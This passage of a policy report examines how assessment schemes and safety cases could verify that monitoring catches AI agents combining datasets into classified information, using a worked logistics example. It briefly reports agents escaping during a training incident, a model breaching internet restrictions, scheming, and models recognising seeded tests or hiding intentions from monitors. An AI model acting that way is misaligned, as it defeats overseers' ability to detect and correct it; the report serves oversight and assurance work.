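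Automated checks have to cover the time between yearly assessments. FedRAMP (2026) recommends one automated method for each indicator in Class B and requires at least two in Class C and four in Class D. The number of methods is a poor measure of quality, since two scripts that read the same log both miss anything the log omits. A nightly seeded combination and a daily reconciliation with the data platforms would be two methods that fail for different reasons. For measures that don't run on machines, such as a procedure for handling alerts, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires a check at least every three months. Staff could neglect alerts for two months between checks, which is long enough for several combinations under a 30-day rule.

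When a provider first applies, it must have verified its package within the past seven days, and the independent assessment must be no more than three months old. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, an assessor can update it by reviewing only what has changed. For agents, that review should cover changes to the model, its instructions, its tools and the way it compacts its history, because any of these can affect whether labels are preserved.

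FedRAMP lets the provider and assessor talk early and often, and even work in the same platform, but the provider may not edit the substance of the findings. The assessor may give advice but should not design a solution and then certify it. If an assessor wrote the code that attaches source labels to summaries, someone else should therefore run the seeded tests. But the provider chooses its assessor from a list of recognised services, which gives assessors some reason to keep providers happy.

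The main weakness on aggregation is in the indicators. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has five on monitoring, logging and auditing, and none of them mentions aggregation or AI agents. They cover who may read the logs, which events are logged, central and tamper-resistant storage, regular review, and configuration testing. Another indicator calls for each user or device to have access only to the resources it needs, and all three logistics agents comply with it.

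A provider could nevertheless add a measure for forbidden combinations under the log review indicator, and an assessor would then have to verify and validate it. FedRAMP decides on certification, but each agency decides whether the service suits its purpose, so an agency could insist on the measure.

### Laboratory assessment of the gateways

Cross-domain solutions, the guarded gateways between security domains, have their own assessment scheme. An office of the National Security Agency (NSA) writes the security requirements and oversees a testing programme, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office's strategy for improving the gateways, *Raise the Bar*, covers their design, development, assessment and use. CSIAC (2024), a defence department information centre, lists version 4.1 of the design requirements, from July 2022, and a companion document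 on the assessment process. The office keeps its standards on Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal network, so outsiders cannot check what the tests include.

The central step is a *lab-based security assessment*. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, a vendor's announcement about its own product, says the assessment takes months and includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Products that pass can join a baseline list. The Air Force Research Laboratory's gateway software joined that list after months in the lab, and sites can now select it for transfers at levels up to Top Secret, according to the laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*. Other officials still have to approve a gateway's use. Owl's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* says the approving body depends on whether the defence department or the intelligence community leads the process.

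This is probably the most demanding technical assessment of any scheme here, but it would do little about the logistics example. Message 4410 is well formed, carries the label "Unclassified" and goes to a domain that may receive it, so a gateway that lets it through is working correctly. Months of attacks on the gateway would not change that. A listing better supports the part of the provider's claim that says data cannot bypass the gateway's checks. It also gives an assessor more reason to trust the gateway's record of transfers during reconciliation.

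Raise the Bar may not apply to the three domains, which are all unclassified, because it covers gateways that protect classified US government information and gateways for sale abroad. It would apply to a gateway that carried the domains' logs up to a Secret system to be joined and sent alerts back down. The agency would then have a thoroughly tested gateway between the monitor and the domains, but perhaps an ordinary one between the agents.

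### Australia's scale of evidence

In Australia, assessors under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) examine systems against the government's *Information Security Manual*. The Australian Signals Directorate endorses the assessors and publishes the manual. An IRAP assessor reports on how well a system's controls work, and an authorising officer in the agency decides whether to approve the system. Under the manual, cloud services should have an IRAP assessment at least every 24 months. The Directorate's own assessors, or its delegates, examine Top Secret systems.

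The Directorate also ranks evidence by quality in its assessment guide for the Essential Eight, a set of basic defences such as patching and backups. The ranking was not designed for agents, but an assessor can still apply it to the logistics monitor.

| Quality | Kind of evidence | Example for the logistics monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | A simulated activity that tests the control | A staged combination about unit 31 produces an alert |
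| Good | The configuration, viewed in the system itself | The assessor opens the monitor and reads the three-dataset rule |
| Fair | A copy of the configuration, such as a report or screenshot | The provider sends a screenshot of the rule |
| Poor | A policy or a spoken statement of intent | The provider's handbook promises to watch for aggregation |

This ranking is the clearest that any of the schemes has published, and an official can use it to sort a large file of evidence quickly. But it grades only how the assessor learned something, so a high grade doesn't show that the assessor examined the right thing. Suppose a tester feeds three labelled records directly to the operations monitor and the alarm goes off. This test would rank as excellent because it simulates an activity, but it leaves out the summary that defeats the monitor in practice. Reviewing the configuration would earn a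 lower grade, but it might have shown that the monitor ignores the sources of incoming messages.

The manual does address aggregation in databases. Where users could work out more sensitive information by combining separate pieces of content, it calls for restricted database views together with user roles. This gives an IRAP assessor a control to start from, but it only limits what users can see within a database. The three logistics agents use different databases, and each sees only what its role allows.

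### GovAssure in the United Kingdom

The Cabinet Office launched GovAssure in 2023 to check the cyber security of government departments. It uses the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, which has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting events and limiting their impact. Each objective divides into principles and outcomes, and lists of indicators help a department judge whether an outcome is achieved, partly achieved or not achieved.

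A department first identifies its essential services and the critical systems that support them, and each system gets a baseline or an enhanced target profile. The department then assesses itself, and an independent reviewer checks the self-assessment against the evidence. Finally, the department draws up an improvement plan. The process runs in yearly cycles, but a department does not put every system through it each year.

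The scheme assesses departments, so a company that supplies agents doesn't submit anything to it directly. If the logistics system were British, the department would have to obtain the provenance records and test results from the provider, preferably under a term in the contract. The result would also depend largely on how the reviewer read the detection objective. The framework is mainly about attacks and failures that disrupt essential services. Nobody attacks the logistics agents and nothing stops working, so a department could reasonably rate its detection as achieved without considering aggregation. However, British classification policy recognises new data formed through association, and a reviewer who knows the policy could raise aggregation under risk management instead.

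### Guidance written for agents

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53 to AI through *overlays*, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), and the project changed its name to match on 20 October. NIST plans for the renamed project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), to cover five use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems.

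At the time of the renaming, the project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for either kind of agent system. A provider that claims to follow NIST's agent overlays should therefore have to show which document it means. The multi-agent overlay would be the natural place for a control on combinations across agents, since the existing controls on logging and information flow do not require one.

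Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), has proposed a project on how to identify agents and manage their permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the draft, which was open for comment until 2 April 2026. The centre wants organisations to treat each agent as an identifiable entity instead of running it under shared credentials. The project would look at logs that trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. Such logs would fill two fields of the provenance record in the logistics example, but not the fields for inputs and labels.

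Another question in the paper is whether an agent's permissions should change as its circumstances change, which is closer to the problem of aggregation. A permission that depended on what an agent had already read could have stopped the operations agent on day 9. However, the project would focus on organisations that can see and control the agents on their own systems, and its examples are office assistants, security tools and software development. No single organisation can see and control the agents across all three logistics domains.

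On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. They address organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly before deployment, according to The Vanguard USA. The National Law Review adds that they can also apply to organisations that deploy agents. Several of the practices would give an assessor useful evidence about monitoring:

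- Independent external auditors assess the protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection.
- Humans and AI systems try to defeat the monitors, and operators place canaries to catch agents outside their permitted area.
- Operators keep tamper-resistant, timestamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct what an agent did.
- Humans verify the key facts after an incident, and models from a different family cross-check them.
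- Before agents restart, operators confirm that the monitors work and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The cross-check by a different family of models would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, because their analysis agents ran one of the models involved in the attack.

The definition of an incident is less helpful. An *SI control incident* occurs when agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that an attacker directs through hidden instructions count as instructed. In the logistics example, each agent did the work it was given and read only what it was allowed to read, so an operator could argue that nothing uninstructed happened. An official could reply that nobody had instructed the operations agent to disclose a Secret assessment. Until someone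 settles the point, a provider might leave out the message of day 9 and report a year without control incidents. The contract should therefore keep the definition in the provider's claim, which does not depend on the agent's instructions.

The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Congress is also considering a bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Neither the benchmark nor the bill would require a provider to run seeded tests for aggregation. NIST, however, has begun to test models on sequestered data, which their developers have not seen, in a testbed programme that ExecutiveGov reports it launched in July. A similar arrangement would suit tests for aggregation, with the classification authority holding the test cases.

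### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

Providers often also offer commercial reports, because they already have them for other customers. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

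The company describes its system and names the controls that the auditor will test. If the provider of the logistics agents lists the control "staff review agent logs every week", the auditor will take a sample of weeks and look for signs of a review. The control may pass in every domain, because staff did review the logs and no single log contained anything to find. A provider could list a control on forbidden combinations, and the auditor's tests of it would be worth reading, but the report would cover the provider's own system and probably not the allied organisation's.

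FedRAMP accepts a recent SOC 2 Type II report as a starting point only for Class A, its lowest class, and adds its own requirements. It tells providers that "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful".

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, and set up a process for correcting problems. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. If the provider has identified aggregation as a risk, a certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody there is responsible for it. The auditor does not certify that a particular monitor works, so an organisation could hold a valid certificate while its agents sent the planner a Secret assessment.

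### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Main method | Frequency | Aggregation by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53A | Examine, interview and test | The agency decides | Not specifically, but a seeded test fits the test method |
| SP 800-37 | A senior official weighs the evidence and the risk | Before operation, then under the agency's monitoring plan | Only if the package raises it |
| FedRAMP 20x, Class C | Automated checks and independent technical assessment | Automated checks throughout, assessor at least yearly | No indicator on monitoring or logging mentions it |
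| Raise the Bar | Laboratory assessment with penetration tests | Before a product joins the baseline list | The criteria are not public |
| IRAP | Assessment against the *Information Security Manual* | At least every 24 months for cloud services | Covers users of databases, not groups of agents |
| GovAssure | Self-assessment with independent review | Yearly cycles for selected systems | Not specifically |
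| COSIS | Planned overlays for SP 800-53 | Not yet applicable | No agent draft listed by 20 October 2026 |
| NCCoE agent identity project | Proposed demonstration and guide | Not yet applicable | Asks whether permissions should change with an agent's circumstances |
| Practices of October 2026 | External auditors, attacks on monitors, canaries | Before runs begin and before agents restart | Only if the combination counts as uninstructed |
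| SOC 2 Type II | An auditor tests the controls that the provider lists | Usually yearly | Only if the provider lists such a control |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Audit of how an organisation manages AI | Yearly, with a new certificate every three years | Only as a risk the provider may have identified |

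## How an assessor decides whether the evidence is sufficient

An assessor of the logistics agents may hold a joined log, a set of attestation quotes, the results of 100 seeded tests and a SOC 2 report. The amount of evidence does not show whether the monitoring works, because several items may support the same point and leave another unsupported. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a stated claim to the evidence for it and to the known doubts, which makes such gaps visible.

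### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did.

Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby, builds a case from six parts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines these parts, and the table applies them to one small claim about the logistics agents.

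| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system | The agents' log contains every read |
| Evidence | An established fact that bears directly on the claim | The data platforms' list of reads, matched with the log |
| Argument | The rule that connects the evidence to the claim | Every read goes through a platform, so the list would reveal any read that the log lacks |
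| Side claim | A further assumption that the argument needs | The provider cannot edit the platforms' list |
| Defeater | A doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence | The list contains 60 reads that the log lacks |
| Theory | A reusable template for part of a case | A standard argument that a log is complete, which the provider can use again for each data platform |

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim. The 60 missing reads rebut the small claim in the table. They only undercut the larger claim that the monitor reports every forbidden combination, because nobody has found a combination that it missed, but there is less reason to believe it would have caught one.

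The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends that the people who build a case actively search for defeaters, to guard against confirmation bias, and record each one with their response. If a provider's case records no defeaters, the provider probably did not search hard for them.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim much like the one about the logistics agents, that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. A doubt about the evidence can be defeated, mitigated or kept as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby set the residual doubt aside and weigh the rest of the evidence. In the example the doubt concerns speed, so the remaining evidence suggests that the monitoring can detect attacks, but not that it does so within a day. An assessor should be wary of setting the doubt aside when the time limit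 is part of the claim. A provider that cannot show that its alerts arrive on time should change the claim instead.

The same paper notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient evidence, presumably because it depends on the use. Somebody has to choose one, preferably before seeing the results. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that US agencies define the results they expect before an evaluation and compare the actual results with them. It also recommends writing acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes. The memorandum is about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but the advice applies equally well to aggregation. An official who had set a maximum miss rate of 5% would reject a monitor that missed two of 100 staged combinations, because the upper limit on its miss rate would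 be 6.2%. If the official set the maximum after seeing that result, they might choose 7% and accept the monitor.

### Safety cases at AI companies

AI companies have only recently taken up the idea of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

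OpenAI's September guidelines include write-once storage for agents' transcripts, live monitoring and alerts to a person on call. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. An authorising official would therefore learn little about agents on a government network from a safety case that followed them. The guidelines also include dissents in the form of *pre-mortems*, in which people explain beforehand how a plan could fail. These would be worth copying, because the provider's engineers probably know about weaknesses that no assessor would think to look for.

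In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He adds that judgements about such cases would be unprincipled, that there would be strong pressure to continue, and that companies could carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval.

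The first part of this objection is much weaker against a claim about listed combinations of datasets, because each test has a right answer and software can check source labels without anyone understanding the model. The part about pressure applies in full, because the department is buying these agents to combine data, and an official who refuses them will have to explain the delay to people who want them.

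### A case for the logistics agents

The assessor first has to decide what counts as part of the system. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves out risks for which the designer is responsible, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer cannot control. If each domain had its own boundary, the logistics agents would get three separate safety cases. Each case would be sound, but none would cover the combination on day 9. The boundary therefore has to include all three domains, the agents' memories and every route between them, but not what planners hear in informal conversation.

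Long also describes how a safety case states the conditions for which it holds. Here these would include the listed agents and tools, the four datasets and roughly 20,000 workflows a day. The top claim is then:

> When records about one unit from any three of the four datasets come together within 30 days in an output, message or memory not authorised for Secret, the responsible security officer reads a report of it within 15 minutes.

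Five sub-claims support it. The test times and dates are invented for the example, and the other figures come from the reconciliation and the seeded tests described earlier.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the monitor receives every read and every transfer | The platforms served 10,000 reads, and the log contains 9,940 | Nobody has explained the other 60 |
| Integrity: nobody has altered the entries | A hash chain with hourly outside timestamps; the official's staff hold the first key | The provider could alter entries before the next timestamp |
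| Detection: the monitor recognises a forbidden combination in the entries it receives | 100 seeded tests without a miss, so a miss rate of at most about 3% | Only five tests used 12 agents over 29 days |
| Response: the officer reads the alert in time | In all 100 tests, the officer opened the alert within 12 minutes | Every alert came during office hours |
| Currency: the evidence applies to the system now running | Daily quotes match the monitor that the testers used | The quotes do not cover the agents' tools |

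Fifteen minutes is a demanding limit. If the domains sent their log entries to the monitor once an hour, only a quarter of the combinations would arrive in time, so the example assumes that they send them every two minutes. OpenAI's figures give a rough comparison. In September its monitoring flagged a model's breach of its internet restrictions within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When the company replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. Neither case clearly shows an alert reaching a person within 15 minutes, and both involved conspicuous behaviour, whereas the operations agent on day 9 only opens a report and sends a short message.

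The agency can easily resolve the doubt about office hours by staffing the post at night or stopping the agents when the officer goes home. Resolving the doubt about long, complicated cases requires more tests of such cases, because five tests without a failure still leave an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate.

Currency needs the most upkeep, because each change to the system affects different parts of the case.

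| Change | Sub-claims that need new evidence |
|---|---|
| New model in the agents | Detection, because the agents may word, store and pass on information differently |
| New tool | Coverage first, then detection for data that comes through the tool |
| New data platform or gateway | Coverage, integrity and response |
| New rule in the classification guide | Detection |
| New staff rota | Response |

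An old test set may also be unsuitable for a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that could work on a task for a long time, and that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. If the logistics agents were given a model with a longer memory, that would be a reason to add tests in which the third dataset arrives just before the 30 days end.

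### Why the evidence is insufficient

The evidence does not support the top claim while the 60 reads remain unexplained, whatever the test results. Confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in every premise, as *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) notes. If C₁ to C₅ are the five sub-claims, and the top claim needs all of them, then:

> P(C₁ and C₂ and C₃ and C₄ and C₅) ≤ the smallest P(Cᵢ)

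If an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the log covers every route, no number of successful tests can raise confidence in the top claim above 50%. The formula is useful for finding this limit but not for calculating a final score, since Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

A provider might reply that the tests ran on the live system, so any gap in the log would have caused a miss. This reply is weaker than it sounds. A hundred tests with three reads each involve 300 reads. Even if the tests lost reads at the same random rate as everyday work, the chance that none of the 300 would be missing is:

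> 0.994³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

A perfect score would therefore occur about one time in six even with the gap still there. Under the same assumption, an assessor would need 166 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing read. If the missing reads all came through a tool that the test agents never used, no number of tests would reveal them.

### Which evidence would change the verdict

The investigation described earlier found harmless explanations for 53 of the 60 reads. The other seven came through a search tool that does not log its reads, so the explanation turns an unknown gap into a known one. To close it, the provider would have to do the following:

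1. Identify the unit, dataset and recipient for each of the seven reads, and check whether any of them completed a forbidden combination. If one did, the top claim was false for that period.
2. Make the search tool log each read, and make the platforms refuse any request that has no log entry.
3. Add the seven reads to the recipients' histories. Otherwise the monitor would go on undercounting for up to 30 days after the repair.
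4. Reconcile another 30 days of reads.
5. Run seeded tests through the search tool, including some with 12 agents over 29 days.

Suppose the second reconciliation finds all of another 10,000 reads in the log, the new tests produce no misses, and an officer is on duty at night. By the rule of three, the reconciliation result would mean that at most about 0.03% of reads are missing from the log, and that at most about 0.09% of combinations have a missing part. As with the tests, this assumes that losses are independent.

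The assessor could then accept a claim that the monitoring reports at least 97% of listed combinations within 15 minutes, on routes like those tested. The original claim made no exception for misses, and no finite number of tests could have supported that. If two listed combinations occur a day, the monitoring could still miss up to about 22 a year, and the official would have to decide whether that is tolerable for this unit's movements.

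### Requirements and trade-offs

Some shortcomings make other evidence worthless, while others only make the remaining risk larger. This suggests a division between requirements that the provider has to meet one by one and qualities that an official can trade against each other. The requirements are:

- Every read and transfer has a log entry, or an explanation that leaves no gap.
- Someone other than the provider can detect changes to the log.
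- The authority that classifies the data supplied the list of forbidden combinations.
- Alerts reach a person who has the power to act on them.
- The evidence comes from the version of the system that is running.

The miss rate, the number of false alarms, the delay, the amount of text the monitor can read and the cost can be traded off against one another, within limits that the official sets beforehand. In an example with two monitors, one person works an eight-hour shift and spends ten minutes on each alert, so they can review 48 alerts a day. Two forbidden combinations occur among the day's 20,000 workflows.

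| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alerts a day | 202 | 22 |
| Share of alerts that the officer can examine | 24% | 100% |
| Share of combinations that the officer finds | 23% | 95% |

Monitor B misses more than twice as many combinations as the other monitor, but the officer finds four times as many with it. An official who ranked the two by detection rate would therefore choose the wrong one. But strength in one area cannot make up for failing a requirement, so a very low false-alarm rate does not compensate for a log that the provider can rewrite.

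This division is an analysis, not an official standard, and another assessor might reasonably include a maximum delay among the requirements. Official work on evidence for advanced AI is still at an early stage. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to mandate requirements. OpenAI wants international standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

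### Monitoring by the provider or by the agency

The provider knows its agents best and can see things that a customer normally cannot. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. An agency that rents a model through an interface has no access to that internal activity, and it may also lack the staff to pause an agent overnight.

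The case for the agency rests on incentives and on access to the records. Any alert could be bad news for a provider that wants its contract renewed. OpenAI's internal oversight includes a safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, but neither answers to the customer. Outsiders also have trouble checking a company's measurements. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that third parties cannot verify the capability figures OpenAI published, because they come from the company's internal code. The agency controls the data platforms and can see the agents of several providers at once.

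The agency has a better case than the provider for running the check on the logistics rule, because the check needs only the unit, dataset, date and recipient, not access to the model's internals. The provider would supply the labels and keep its own monitors for behaviour that no list describes. A smaller agency without the staff for this could let the provider run the check too, as long as the agency keeps control of the reconciliation, the signing key and the seeded tests.

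A third possibility is to rely on independent evaluators working inside the AI company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could check whether a provider has told its customers about every known fault, which an agency can hardly do from outside. But the pledges were part of a debate about the pace of AI development, and an evaluator in a company's offices would not automatically have access to a government's logs. An official relying on one should find out who pays the evaluator, what the evaluator may publish and whether the work includes the monitoring of customers' agents.

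### Access to a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers often withhold this text from customers, but assessors have good reasons to want it. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. The reasoning can also show that an agent has recognised a seeded test, in which case the tester should discard the result. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to models because a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine the assessment.

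Providers object that a competitor could use the traces to train a rival model. They also object that a trace is text the model wrote and may not describe what led to the answer, which is a more serious problem for an assessor. OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model in training, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. According to InfoCom, the company has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A trace with no sign of unauthorised aggregation is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, although a trace that does show signs of it deserves attention.

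For listed combinations, the surrounding software records the sources whether or not the model mentions them, so neither side's argument matters much. Traces would be more useful for finding combinations that nobody has listed, but they also need protection. If the operations agent reasons on day 9 that unit 7 cannot move without help, the trace contains the Secret assessment even if the agent never sends a message. A workable compromise is for cleared assessors to read a sample on the provider's premises, in a system authorised for Secret, and take away only their findings.

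### Assessors who cannot see every domain

If an assessor has access to the logistics and operations domains but not to the ally's, the agency could appoint a separate assessor for each domain. Security officers generally prefer to divide knowledge this way, because a person who can read everything is also a risk. But three assessors who each look at one domain would repeat the mistake of the three monitors. All three could write favourable reports even though none had followed message 4410 across the boundary.

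The agency can reduce this problem without giving anyone full access. The assessors would agree on test cases about the invented unit 31, whose records contain nothing sensitive, and stage them across all three domains. Each assessor would then report what left their domain, what arrived and which source labels were attached, and one person would compare the reports. If logistics sent a message with two source labels and operations received it with none, that person would see that the labels had been lost, without anyone seeing a real record from another domain.

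This works for tests but not for investigating a real alert, which requires the actual text. If the ally will not let any outsider see its log, the assessor should limit the verdict to the two domains that could be inspected and mark the third as unknown. The verdict would then cover the combination on day 9 but not the planner's answer on day 22.

### Periodic or continuous assessment

A yearly assessment lets an independent person examine the system in depth and question the people who run it. It also costs less and applies to a definite version of the system. Its weakness is that the system can change between assessments. Tallam describes how systems of agents drift during normal operation, as teams change members and staff update agents without reviewing their permissions, and argues for checking authority continuously and at every boundary.

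If a fault stopped the monitor from detecting forbidden combinations at some random time between two yearly assessments, it would last six months on average. At two forbidden combinations a day, about 365 would go unreported. A seeded test run every night would find the fault within a day, after about two had gone unreported.

Continuous checks, however, find only the kinds of fault they were written to find. The provider usually writes them, and people get used to seeing them pass. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that evaluation methods for agents can be sensitive to minor changes in meaning and only partly capture real conditions. If the nightly test always used the same wording, it could pass for months while a request with different wording got through. The agency needs both continuous checks and a yearly assessment, with the assessor spending less time on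 the agents and more on whether the nightly checks are still the right ones.

### What the official may do with incomplete evidence

The authorising official will usually have to decide with incomplete evidence. For example, the provider may have traced the seven reads to the search tool but need two months to repair it.

The official can refuse, which is the right decision if the provider cannot identify the seven reads, or if a single disclosure could lead to deaths. Refusal also has a drawback, because staff may go on combining the same records by hand, with no monitor, or may use unapproved tools.

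The official can also narrow the datasets. With three datasets instead of four, only one forbidden combination remains. With two, the agents cannot form any, so the official needs proof that they cannot reach the other two datasets, but no longer needs proof of detection. The agents could still match maintenance schedules with supply stocks, which would help the workshop but not the planner. Apollo Research similarly recommends that testing of models in operation start with low stakes and unclassified information.

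A shorter authorisation limits how long a weakness can last. At two combinations a day, a monitor that misses 3% of them would miss about five in 90 days and about 22 in a year. The daily risk stays the same, so a shorter authorisation makes sense only if something will improve before it ends. Otherwise the official will face the same decision in three months with the same evidence.

Finally, the official can accept the risk in writing. The statement should be specific enough for a successor to see what the official knew:

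> The three agents may operate until 31 March. One search tool does not log its reads. It made seven in the last 30 days, and none completed a forbidden combination. Until the provider repairs the tool, the monitor may miss any combination that includes data from it. I accept this risk because the transport plan cannot wait. If the tool still does not log its reads on 1 March, the agents lose access to it.

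In such a statement, the official accepts only the risk that a forbidden combination will go unnoticed. This does not make an unclassified domain fit to hold Secret information, so if staff find a forbidden combination there, they still have to treat it as a disclosure, report it and contain it.
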